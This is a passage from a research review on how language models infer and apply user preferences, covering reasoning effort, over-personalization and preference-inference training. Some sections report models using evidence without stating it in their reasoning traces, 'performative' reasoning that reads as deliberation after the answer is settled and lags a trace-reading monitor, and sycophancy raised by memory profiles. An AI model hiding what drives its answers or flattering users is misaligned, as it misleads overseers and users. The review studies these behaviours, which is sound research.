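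Failure to understand the implicit evidence explains at most part of the difference. The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference over 80% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the models' ratings of how clear the evidence was, the decision still appeared in traces 13 to 14 percentage points more often for explicit preferences.

With more reasoning effort, the two GPT-OSS models stated the decision in their traces more often but followed the preference about as often as before. The judge may also have found more such statements simply because the traces were longer. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, more reasoning did not consistently reduce how often they used the preference without saying so.

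Instructing the models to attribute information to its source didn't solve the problem either. It narrowed the gap in unstated use between user messages and tools for seven models, but for four of them it did so mostly by increasing unstated use for user messages.

Most reactions in a chat are implicit, and a tool may retrieve stored notes about earlier reactions. These results suggest that reasoning traces may often omit such evidence even when it shapes the answer. But Gema and colleagues studied views and expertise rather than tastes, and none of the evidence in their study was a reaction to an earlier answer.

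The researchers also didn't test whether the stated decision caused the answer. An answer can match the user's view by chance, though they reduced this risk by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A model may also have settled on its answer before the trace shows it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems.

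The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at many points in each reasoning trace, using three methods. A probe predicted the answer from the activations up to that point. In forced answering, the researchers cut off the trace and made the model answer immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. The paper calls this performative reasoning, because the text still reads like deliberation after the model has become confident. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

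The researchers also measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace, where 0 means they changed at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on the recall questions and 0.01 on the science problems. GPT-OSS scored 0.44 and 0.23, so some of its reasoning may have been performative even on the harder problems.

Other parts of the traces reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's estimate also shifted a lot. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut the generated text by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science problems, with similar accuracy.

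Ordinary linear probes performed near chance on this task, probably because information about the answer moves as the trace grows. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each part of the text. Tracking an inferred preference through a trace may require a similar probe.

Deciding whether the student likes jazz could be more like answering a recall question than solving a physics problem. If so, the model might settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the extended reasoning would add little. The model could still have used the reactions, because it processes the whole conversation before the trace begins.

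Forced answering, which makes the model answer at several points in its reasoning, could test whether reasoning changes its conclusion when the topics of a conversation and the user's reactions suggest different preferences. If the model first names jazz and switches to woodworking after discussing the user's flat replies in its trace, the reasoning has probably changed its conclusion. If it names woodworking from the start, the reasoning wasn't needed.

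### Which method can separate topics from reactions

| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether activations contain information about the student's liking for jazz, and whether this changes with the reactions | Whether the model uses the information |
| Steering | Whether changing that information changes the answer | Which messages the information came from |
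| Asking for assumptions | What the model states about the student | Whether the same assumption shapes its other answers |
| Reading the trace | Which topics and reactions the model mentions | Whether they affected the answer |
| Forced answering | When the answer settles | Which messages settled it |
| Changing topics or reactions and rerunning | Which of them affects the answer | How the effect arises inside the model |

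Only the last method directly tests whether a model relies on topics or reactions. It could also test Kim and colleagues' explanation of DeepSeek-R1's errors, which they based on the preferences the model inferred. If the model took a preference from the wrong conversation, changing the feedback in that conversation should change the preference it infers.

Probes are most useful when changing the student's reaction doesn't affect the model's answer. If the probe's estimate of the student's preference doesn't change either, the model may have missed the reaction, or the probe may be a poor one. If the estimate does change, the information was available but didn't affect the answer. Outside researchers can tell these cases apart only for open models, because probes need access to the activations. With closed models, they can still change the conversation and compare the answers.

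## Whether longer reasoning improves the use of an inferred preference

A model that has correctly inferred that the student likes woodworking can still ignore this in an answer, or mention woodworking where it isn't relevant. To use a preference well, the model has to recall it, determine whether it is relevant to the new request, and if so, adapt the answer to it. Longer reasoning could help with each of these steps, but most tests so far have found little improvement.

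*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), which counts allergies as preferences, describes a user who mentions a peanut allergy in an email that the assistant polishes. If the assistant doesn't recall the allergy when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it may suggest pad thai with crushed peanuts.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the assistant wrongly treats that preference as relevant and recommends fast tracks. An assistant can also fail to apply a relevant preference, such as when its prompt contains the line "This user has a pollen allergy" and it still recommends a spring picnic in an open field.

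### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni tested recall and use separately, with 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users from PersonaMem-v2. The Know test is a direct question about the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test is a request that doesn't mention the preference but depends on it, such as a request for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. An answer passes if it takes the preference into account better than the same model's answer without any memory of the user. The utilization rate is the share of recalled preferences that the model also acts on.

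Each preference appeared in three versions of the conversation. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which had the whole history in its prompt:

| How the user revealed the preference | Passed Know test | Passed Act test | Utilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it outright | 99.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 56.1% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| Implied it through behavior | 80.9% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

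Even when Gemini almost always recalled a preference, more than a quarter of its answers didn't reflect it. Across the three versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 16 systems, acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Health and therapy preferences had the lowest utilization rates, although therapy preferences were the easiest to recall.

The Act test has some noise. When users mentioned preferences in passing, Gemini passed the Act test 38% of the time, but the other two figures imply that it passed both tests only 26% of the time. In the 12% of cases where it passed only the Act test, it either used information that it hadn't reported when asked or passed by luck.

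GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16% of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, it acted on 55%. Among 722 cases where GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test, adding the original passage to the prompt fixed the answer in 31%, so Mem0 had failed to retrieve it. Another 53% were fixed only when the prompt stated the preference outright. In the remaining 16%, the model failed even with the preference stated.

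Most of these failures therefore happened before the model could apply the preference. It could answer a direct question about the preference, but it didn't retrieve the evidence or infer the preference when a request called for it. Extended reasoning might help by letting the model make that inference before it responds. The study didn't compare models with thinking on and off, so it can't show whether this works.

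### Preferences that don't apply

In the Act test, using a preference can only help a model, but many real requests have nothing to do with what the user likes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes over-personalization as remembering the right thing but using it too often, too explicitly or in the wrong context. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given a user's profile or memories left out useful options they would otherwise have included.

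Feng, Gan and colleagues built a test called RPEval, in which a model must decide whether to ignore a preference, use it to support a general answer or let it dominate the answer. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that should be ignored. DeepSeek-V3 identified 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. When the models wrote answers, they rarely overlooked a relevant preference. More often, they restricted the answer to what the user already liked or added personalized suggestions the user didn't need.

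The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The evidence is thin because it comes from only four models, and the smallest did worst.

In one test with several preferences in the prompt, general chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of answers that handled every preference correctly from 1% to 7%, but accuracy on individual preferences stayed at about 40%. RP-Reasoner, a more structured method, handled every preference correctly in 24% of answers and reached 52% accuracy on individual preferences.

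RP-Reasoner lists things the user might want. For each one, it has the model rate how closely the user's request resembles what someone who wanted that would have written. It combines this rating with how plausible the possibility is, given the user's known preferences. For example, someone who wanted lively music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the method rejects that interpretation. This procedure approximates Bayes' rule. As with LAIP, prompting the model to make a specific comparison helped much more than a general instruction to reason.

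### Judging relevance while writing an answer

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models often judge a preference's relevance well when that is their only task. On RPEval's explicit preferences, four newer models correctly rejected 74% to 81% of the irrelevant ones. The original study reported 6% to 38%, but it used different models and prompts. When the same newer models wrote answers, they used many of the preferences they had rejected.

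GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on two measures. The preference fulfillment rate is the average score for how well the answers reflect the preferences they should use, and the preference leakage rate is the average score for how much they reflect preferences they should leave out.

The gap was widest on *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models leave out preferences that don't suit the situation, such as a casual habit in a message to a formal recipient. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to judge them, but its leakage score was 9.44 when it wrote the answers.

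Jang and colleagues suggest that having to write an answer makes a model more inclined to use whatever preferences it has. They call this a generation-induced Apply bias. To measure it, they had models label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two labels:

s = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

In one condition, the model was instructed only to give the labels. In another, it was also instructed to write a personalized answer afterward. The added instruction alone raised the average score in all 12 combinations of model and test, before the model had written any of the answer. Replacing it with a neutral instruction to write "Task completed." had little effect or lowered the score.

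The models still scored relevant preferences above irrelevant ones about as reliably as before, but more of the irrelevant ones now scored high enough for the models to use them.

Two fixes support this explanation. Subtracting the average shift from the score before the model chose a label reduced leakage in most cases. So did having the model choose the labels in a separate call, then adding them to the answer prompt. With separate calls, Gemma's leakage on *BenchPreS* fell from 9.44 to 1.06, while fulfillment stayed at 8.2. On RPEval its leakage fell only to about 5, probably because its relevance judgments were already less accurate there.

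### More reasoning, similar leakage

Jang and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort to test whether more reasoning reduces leakage. It should if models over-personalize because they reason too little.

| Test | Score | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | Fulfillment | 7.51 | 7.52 | 7.49 |
| BenchPreS | Leakage | 8.04 | 8.16 | 8.06 |
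| RPEval, explicit preferences | Fulfillment | 7.10 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| RPEval, explicit preferences | Leakage | 7.11 | 7.14 | 7.25 |
| RPEval, implicit preferences | Fulfillment | 5.37 | 5.73 | 5.53 |
| RPEval, implicit preferences | Leakage | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.48 |

Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully reduce over-personalization in this model. Leakage changed by at most 0.2 points, and it was slightly higher at high effort than at low effort on all three tests.

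Even the low setting includes some reasoning, so the comparison with no reasoning comes from Gemma 4 31B, whose thinking can be turned off. Its results on RPEval's implicit preferences are the most relevant here, because the model had to infer those preferences from earlier conversations.

| Gemma 4 31B, implicit preferences | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant preferences it labeled "Apply" | 83% | 94% |
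| Irrelevant preferences it labeled "Suppress" | 74% | 56% |
| Fulfillment | 6.99 | 7.32 |
| Leakage | 6.77 | 7.07 |

With thinking on, Gemma accepted more of the relevant preferences but also more of the irrelevant ones. The labels shifted in the same direction on the other two tests, though less. By contrast, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B rejected more irrelevant implicit preferences than the instruct version (78% against 66%) and leaked less (6.03 against 7.31), but these are separately trained models. So reasoning doesn't always make a model more inclined to use a preference, but it doesn't reliably make a model more selective either.

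Telling the models what to reason about helped. When the prompt instructed Gemma to label each preference in its reasoning trace before answering, leakage on *BenchPreS* fell from 9.57 to 5.08. This was still far above the 1.06 that Gemma reached with a separate call and no thinking.

*BenchPreS* compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 235B, and K-EXAONE with reasoning on and off. Reasoning increased the appropriate use of preferences in both cases. But it also came with stronger instruction-following, which was associated with more use of preferences both where they were appropriate and where they weren't. One possible explanation in the paper is that reasoning models break a prompt into goals and carry out each one, so they treat a stored preference as another instruction to follow.

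Thinking had an inconsistent effect on personalized writing in *MIRROR*, partly because the effect differed between two small Qwen3 models. *MIRROR* compared the models' texts with what each person had written. Thinking raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score for shared words (ROUGE-1) from 0.266 to 0.291, but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.333 to 0.322. METEOR, a second measure of overlap, also rose for the smaller model and fell for the larger one, while BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell slightly for both. These changes are small, and resemblance to one text is a rough measure of personalization, since the same person could have written the piece in many ways.

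*JaleesBench* (2026) found that reasoning had almost no effect in a very different setting, where models act as spiritual companions to users who haven't stated their faith. Turning thinking on changed the scores of Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by at most 0.05. The paper attributes the low scores to models not recognizing the user's outlook. If so, more reasoning can't help much unless it leads the model to recognize that outlook.

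### When personalization makes an answer worse

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models on ten tasks, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Simulated users had preferences about how the model should explain its answer, such as using little jargon or offering reassurance. Each model answered without knowing anything about the user (the baseline), after asking the user questions (discovery), and with a full list of the user's preferences (the oracle). The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model achieved by asking:

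100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

A score of 100 means asking was as good as having the list, and a negative score means the personalized answers suited users less well than generic ones. Of the 210 combinations of model and task, 61 (29.0%) had negative scores. Each score is an average over many scenarios, so the share of individual conversations in which personalization made the answer worse may differ from 29%.

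Reasoning models didn't consistently do better than other models. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o4-mini had positive scores on all ten tasks and o3-mini had negative scores on nine. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had one negative score. Much of the difficulty probably came from asking users too little. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average when they could have asked up to five, and those that asked more tended to suit users better.

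Elicitation can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. Average accuracy on the tasks was 65.2% without personalization, 61.8% when the model was given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when it asked for them. The loss was greatest in competition mathematics, while accuracy rose on common-sense questions. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics ties models to particular ways of solving a problem that don't work when a user needs, say, an explanation without calculus. They didn't test this directly.

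### How an inferred view can feed sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied it using two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and GPT-4.1 Mini. They gave five models either these conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, then asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other forum users. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

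| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant |

The conversations themselves had much smaller effects on the first three models (2 to 12 points) but raised Llama's rate by 25 points. The prompt that came with the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, which may explain part of the difference. For three models, even unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user raised the rate by 5 to 15 points. How accurately a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference, so this kind of sycophancy doesn't seem to require a correct inference about the user.

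Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4, and how accurately the model had guessed those views on a five-step scale. The conversations alone didn't significantly increase the match, but for each step up in the accuracy rating, the match was 0.20 points higher for Claude and 0.12 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini.

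A model that correctly infers that a user is conservative may, without being asked, choose or describe policies in a way that conservatives favor. A request to explain one policy on taxes has many good answers, and some users would welcome one that fits their views. Tailoring the answer becomes harmful when the user wants a balanced account and doesn't realize that the model has tailored it. The study didn't vary how much the models reasoned. But if reasoning makes models better at inferring political views, it could also increase this kind of sycophancy, unless it helps them recognize when to ignore those views.

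### Whether the findings conflict

Reasoning sometimes helps models make inferences about people. Reasoning models did better on average in *CUPID*, and thinking helped two of three models predict people's survey answers. Results were mixed in *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand people in real attempts at persuasion. With thinking on, the largest Qwen-3.5 model tested identified emotions correctly 49% of the time, up from 41%, but a smaller version's accuracy on people's intentions fell from 74% to 67%. The paper suggests that thinking helps most when the evidence is subtle.

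These gains are consistent with the results on leakage because the tests measure different things. In *CUPID*, one hidden preference always applied to the new request, and models that inferred it better also tended to satisfy it better (a correlation of 0.764). In Jang and colleagues' tests, the model should have left out 72% of the preferences. A model that got better at finding preferences but used every one it found would improve on *CUPID* and still over-personalize. It would also act on traits it had made up, like those in the fabricated profiles of *The Personalization Mirage*.

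In both *CUPID* and *Know It, Act on It*, models mostly did well once the prompt stated the relevant preference outright, but they often failed to arrive at that statement without help while answering an ordinary request. This holds even though the two papers seem to disagree about whether models struggle more with inference or with use.

There would be a real conflict if thinking made a model better at inferring preferences but worse at using them in the same conversations. Gemma's results on implicit preferences come closest to showing this, but that test doesn't score what the model inferred separately from whether it thought the preference applied. A better test would run one model with thinking on and off. In separate calls, the model would identify what the student likes, decide whether that matters for a new request, and answer the request. Woodworking should help with some requests,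 such as explaining fractions, and not with others, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

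## Training models to infer preferences

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve how models use preferences, but training can improve how they infer them. Bayesian teaching trained small models to learn from a traveler's choices, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on PersonaMem-v2 questions outperformed GPT-5-Chat. The researchers invented the users in both studies, so they knew each user's preferences.

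Real users don't come with a record of their true preferences, so many methods test an inferred preference by whether it predicts something the user did, such as choosing one answer over another. Some methods use this test to train a model, while others leave the model's weights unchanged and build a procedure around the model.

### AlignXplore

AlignXplore is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that infers a user's preferences from four of their choices. Each choice consists of a post by the user and two replies, one of which the user preferred. The model reasons about the choices, then writes a description of the user's preferences, for example that they like formal language. Its training data come from AlignX, a large dataset based on forum discussions that covers 90 kinds of preference.

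The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, in two stages. In the first, a more advanced model wrote reasoning and descriptions for 3,980 cases, with hints about which kinds of preference each choice might reveal. The developers kept only the examples whose descriptions led to a correct prediction about the user, and trained the small model to reproduce them.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 7,000 other cases, with four attempts at each. A separate judging model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the description from each attempt and predicted which of two replies to another post the user preferred. The reward was:

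R = 1[J(y₊ | x, d) > J(y₋ | x, d)] × F

Here x is the other post, d is the description, y₊ is the reply the user preferred and y₋ is the one they didn't. J is the judging model's probability that the user prefers a given reply. The bracketed part is 1 if J is higher for y₊ than for y₋, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Training then made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

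The reward depends only on whether the description helps another model predict a choice, not on whether the reasoning is sound or the description is true.

The developers tested the descriptions on new AlignX cases and on P-Soups, which covers three kinds of preference that weren't in the training data: expertise, informativeness and style.

| What the judging model received | AlignX | P-Soups (average) |
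|---|---|---|
| The four choices, with no description | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Description by the base model, before training | 57.6% | 51.2% |
| Description after the first stage only | 61.8% | 55.6% |
| Description after reinforcement learning only | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Description by AlignXplore (both stages) | 65.3% | 62.6% |
| Description by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Description by Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 57.6% | 61.1% |
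| Description by Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| True preference | 64.6% | 81.2% |

Different versions of the AlignXplore paper report average gains over the base model of 11.05% and 15.49%. The average gain from the scores here is 10.5 percentage points across the four test sets (AlignX and the three parts of P-Soups). Some of that gain only makes up for the base model's low starting scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same size, outscored the base model on P-Soups without this training, and AlignXplore beats it by an average of less than 5 points.

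Both stages helped, and reinforcement learning helped more. The base model's descriptions were mostly general. After the first stage, they included specific kinds of preference, such as communication style. After both stages, they also covered what to prioritize and what to avoid. Reinforcement learning without the first stage tended to produce generic descriptions about qualities such as helpfulness.

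The two Qwen3-32B rows compare the same model with thinking on and off. Thinking raised its scores by 6 to 7 points, which is some of the clearest evidence that extended reasoning can improve preference inference. But the model only chose between two replies to the same post, so it never had to weigh a question's topic against a user's reaction.

On AlignX, AlignXplore's descriptions scored slightly higher than the true preferences. This is probably due to the limits of the judging model, because with stronger judging models the true preferences scored 74% and 79%, while AlignXplore's descriptions scored only about 68%.

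### Rewarding judgments or responses

The developers also tried a response reward, based on a model that writes replies. An attempt earned this reward if its description raised the model's probability of writing the preferred reply more than that of writing the other reply. During training, the response reward fluctuated around 0.5, which is chance level, while the judgment reward rose steadily, even without the first stage. Training with the response reward gave final scores of 61.7% on AlignX and 56.9% on P-Soups, compared with 65.3% and 62.6% with the judgment reward.

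The probability of a whole reply depends on its length, fluency and exact wording, which mostly have nothing to do with the user. Learning that the user likes formal language changes that probability only a little, so a reward based on it is mostly noise. A judging model avoids this problem by answering the relevant question directly.

Improving a model's judgments didn't always improve its writing. On a test of which reply the description made more probable, AlignXplore raised the score from 70% to 79% on P-Soups, but the score on AlignX stayed at about 49%. Even the true preference scored only 53% on AlignX.

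AlignXplore's gains partly carried over to other kinds of evidence. When the model read a user's posts instead of their choices, it scored 62%, compared with 58% for the base model. When the developers reversed every choice and every correct answer, its AlignX score fell by only 3 points, so it hadn't simply learned which replies people usually like.

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) tests a successor, AlignXplore+, on a wider range of tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 65% to 75% on AlignX and from 51% to 58% on PersonaMem, but by only about 1 point on Amazon products and MovieLens films. The model can also update its description of the user as new evidence arrives, instead of reading the whole history at once, but this lowered its PersonaMem score to 55%.

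*POPI* (2025), which also trains a model to summarize preferences, had less success with choices. On AlignX, its summaries worked better than the raw evidence and better than untrained summaries. But when the evidence was choices or posts, they did not do significantly better than having no information about the user, scoring 50% and 51%. They did help significantly when the evidence was demographic.

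### Guess, imitate and compare

AlignXplore learns a general skill from many people's choices. PREDICT and its successor, PROSE, instead check and revise a description of one user, without changing the model's weights. Both learn from things the user has done or written without the assistant's help (*PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024; *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025).

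Suppose a user summarizes news articles in the style of an old radio broadcast. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes its own summary of an article, following its current description of the user's preferences. At first it has no description.
2. It compares its summary with the user's and revises the description to explain the differences.
3. It writes another summary from the revised description and compares again, with up to three rounds in PREDICT and five in PROSE.
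4. It splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and rates from −2 to 2 how well the user's other summaries support each one. It discards any with a low average.

PREDICT's first test was a simple grid world, where ten simulated users collected objects with colors and shapes they liked and avoided ones they disliked. They also picked up neutral objects that were on their way. As with the student's jazz questions, circumstances explain this behavior without any preference.

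GPT-4o inferred each user's preferences from up to five examples, and a program then collected objects to match. The average score was 1.40 with PREDICT and 1.22 with a single guess. It was 2.06 with the true preferences and about 0 with no preferences. Without PREDICT's check against other examples, the score fell to 1.25. The check probably removed some of the false preferences that GPT-4o had inferred from neutral objects.

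PROSE's main test involved writing emails and summaries for users played by GPT-4o, each with hidden style preferences. A model judge rated from −2 to 2 how well each text matched them. These are the averages for four models:

| What the model had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | −1.00 |
| Description by CIPHER, an earlier method | 0.14 |
| Description from a single guess, using PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
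| Description by PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's earlier texts | 1.37 |
| The user's earlier texts and PROSE's description | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

CIPHER was designed to learn from users' edits to a model's drafts, but here it received the same writing samples as PROSE. PROSE did much better, though nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from better prompts. The rest came mostly from the repeated comparisons, with a small contribution from the final check.

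Showing the model the user's earlier texts worked better than any inferred description, except with GPT-4o, where the scores were nearly equal (1.35 for PROSE's descriptions and 1.32 for the texts). The texts helped most with format, such as writing a tweet, and the descriptions helped most with tone, such as being sharply critical. In a small test, 16 participants preferred output based on both the texts and the descriptions to output based on the texts alone 69% of the time.

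To infer the preferences, PROSE needs about six times as many tokens as a single guess. The resulting description of them is about a tenth as long as the earlier texts, and the user can read and correct it.

### Comparing "likes" with "dislikes"

In *Where and What*, the evidence comes from conversation. A shopper talks to an assistant in a virtual store, and the system infers which product the shopper wants. A language model first converts each message into a dialogue act, a short record of what the shopper is doing, such as asking for other options. A second model then estimates the likelihood ratio for every product i in view. Leaving out the terms for changing preferences, it is:

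rᵢ = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | likes i) / P(aₜ | dislikes i)

Here aₜ is the dialogue act at turn t. The system recommends the products with the highest ratios.

For example, a shopper looks at blue jeans, agrees that the size is right and asks what else there is. Suppose 10% of shoppers who liked the jeans would ask that, and 40% of those who disliked them. The ratio for the jeans is then 1/4, even though the shopper's only comment on them was positive. In the paper's example, the shopper eventually chooses grey pants.

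The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, to estimate these probabilities. They tested the full system on two sets of shopping conversations, SIMMC 2.1 and SCREEN.

| Method | Right product ranked first, SIMMC 2.1 | Right product ranked first, SCREEN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 28.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained on the task | 29.5% | 32.1% |
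| Full system without the ratio | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| Full system | 38.8% | 39.4% |

The ratio accounts for 5 to 7 points of the improvement. Much of the rest comes from a component that selects which part of the store to show.

This method uses both what shoppers request and how they react to what they see. It needs no history, so it works for new users. But it needs a list of products to compare, and it infers what someone wants to buy now, which may not be a lasting preference. An assistant would need a list of possible interests instead, such as jazz and woodworking.

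### A direction learned from follow-ups

*UPSHIFT* learns from users' reactions to answers, without putting the preference into words. It compares a model's activations during its first answer in a conversation with those during a later answer, after the user has replied with messages such as "make it shorter". The difference reflects how the user's messages changed the answer. Averaging it over many conversations should cancel out changes that belong to a single subject and keep those that recur:

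v = (1/S) Σₛ (hₛ,later − hₛ,first)

S is the number of conversations, and h is the activations during an answer. When the user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of v to the model's activations, as in the steering experiments described earlier.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and 60 with Qwen3-32B, then asked about ten new topics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared pairs of answers using the users' profiles, and the researchers used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each version, as is done for chess players. With the best settings, steering raised the rating from 1364 to 1605 for the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger one. At gaps of this size, the steered answer should win about four out of five direct comparisons.

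However, much of this improvement may not be specific to the user. In a check with five users, a user's own direction rated only 32 to 72 points above other users' directions for the smaller model, and 37 to 105 points for the larger one. Many users probably ask for similar changes, so a direction from anyone's conversations may improve answers for most people. Adding the direction rather than subtracting it raised ratings more, by 240 to 282 points with the best settings.

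The gains carried over to new topics, but the method needs a history of conversations for each new user and new directions for each new model. A single direction also can't represent preferences that depend on context, like those of the researcher who wants different methods for Dr. Chen and Dr. Park. Because the averaging removes differences in subject, the method is suited to learning that the student likes short answers, not that they like woodworking.

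### Reasoning that predicts what someone does

Explaining someone's behavior afterwards is easy, because many explanations will fit. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who orders orange juice at a café. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but it would fit water at least as well. "I like orange juice" is a better explanation because it would have helped predict the order.

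Recon tests explanations of what a person said by how well they help a model predict it. A model receives a conversation and the person's next message, and writes four possible explanations for the message without revealing its wording. Another copy of the model receives only the earlier conversation and one of the explanations, and predicts what the person would say. A judge compares each prediction with the real message, and Recon keeps the explanation that led to the closest match. It stores these explanations alongside the person's past messages and uses them to predict what the person will say in new conversations.

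Zhu and colleagues tested Recon on two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. They compared it with the usual method, which generates one explanation afterwards without testing it. Excluding ties, predictions based on Recon's explanations were closer to the real message 54.7% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini. With a judge from a different model family, the Qwen3-8B figure was 52.1%, so the advantage is small.

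The researchers also trained models to write explanations, rewarding them when the explanations led to accurate predictions. They tried this only on the prime ministers. After training, Qwen3-4B's win rate was 70%, compared with 59% when it only selected the best of four explanations. Training Qwen3-8B this way did no better than the usual method.

Another form of training made the explanations worse. One model wrote both the reasoning and the prediction, and was rewarded only for the prediction. Its reasoning, when stored as explanations, won only 38% of comparisons. A model can apparently learn to predict well while its written reasoning contains little that another model can use. AlignXplore's training may avoid this problem because a separate model makes the prediction and gets its information about the user from the description.

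Recon's explanations seem to capture something about the individual. For the justices, the win rate was 61% with explanations from the same justice and 49% with explanations from the other, so the stored explanations don't carry over to new people. Zhu and colleagues also point out that an explanation that predicts well may not be the person's real reason.

### Whether the preference needs to be written down

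Results conflict on whether an assistant needs a written description of a user's preferences. In AlignXplore's tests, raw choices did not help without one, but in PROSE's tests, raw examples worked better than a description on average.

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers as each of 50 famous people might. A small model, Zephyr 7B, then had to predict each person's choices from either examples of answers that person had preferred or a persona, a written description of the person's background and preferences. (A later version of the paper is titled *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?*)

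Without further training, neither the examples nor a persona helped Zephyr much. A persona written by GPT-4 made Zephyr's answers slightly worse, and they lost 55% of comparisons with answers written without a persona.

Personas became useful after Zephyr was trained on other people's choices with personas in its prompt. For people it hadn't trained on, personas written by GPT-4 worked better than those written by Zephyr, which in turn worked better than examples. When the trained model wrote answers for these people, those it wrote using a GPT-4 persona beat those it wrote without one in 68% of comparisons.

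Persona quality mattered because a weak persona contains little about the individual. Zephyr's personas shared almost as much wording with a reliable description of a random person (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) as with one of the right person (0.23). For GPT-4's personas, the figures were 0.26 and 0.29.

Tang and colleagues also trained the model to identify the right persona as well as the preferred answer, but saw little improvement. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that training a model to infer a persona doesn't necessarily help it predict choices.

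PROSE and AlignXplore may have given such different results because they used different types of evidence. In PROSE's tests, the user's earlier texts were examples of what the model had to produce, so it could copy their style without working out the user's preference. A model can't copy a choice between two replies in this way, or a reaction such as "Ok, next", which doesn't show what a better answer would look like. An assistant that learns from conversation therefore probably has more need to infer the preference, whether or not it writes the preference down.

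### Which evidence the training rewards

| Method | Learns from | New topics or tasks | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignXplore | Choices between replies | Improved on kinds of preference it hadn't trained on | Needs a few choices, but no new training |
| PREDICT and PROSE | The user's own actions or writing | Tested on new examples of the same tasks | Need examples from each user |
| *Where and What* | Requests and reactions to products | Tested on shopping only | Needs only the current conversation |
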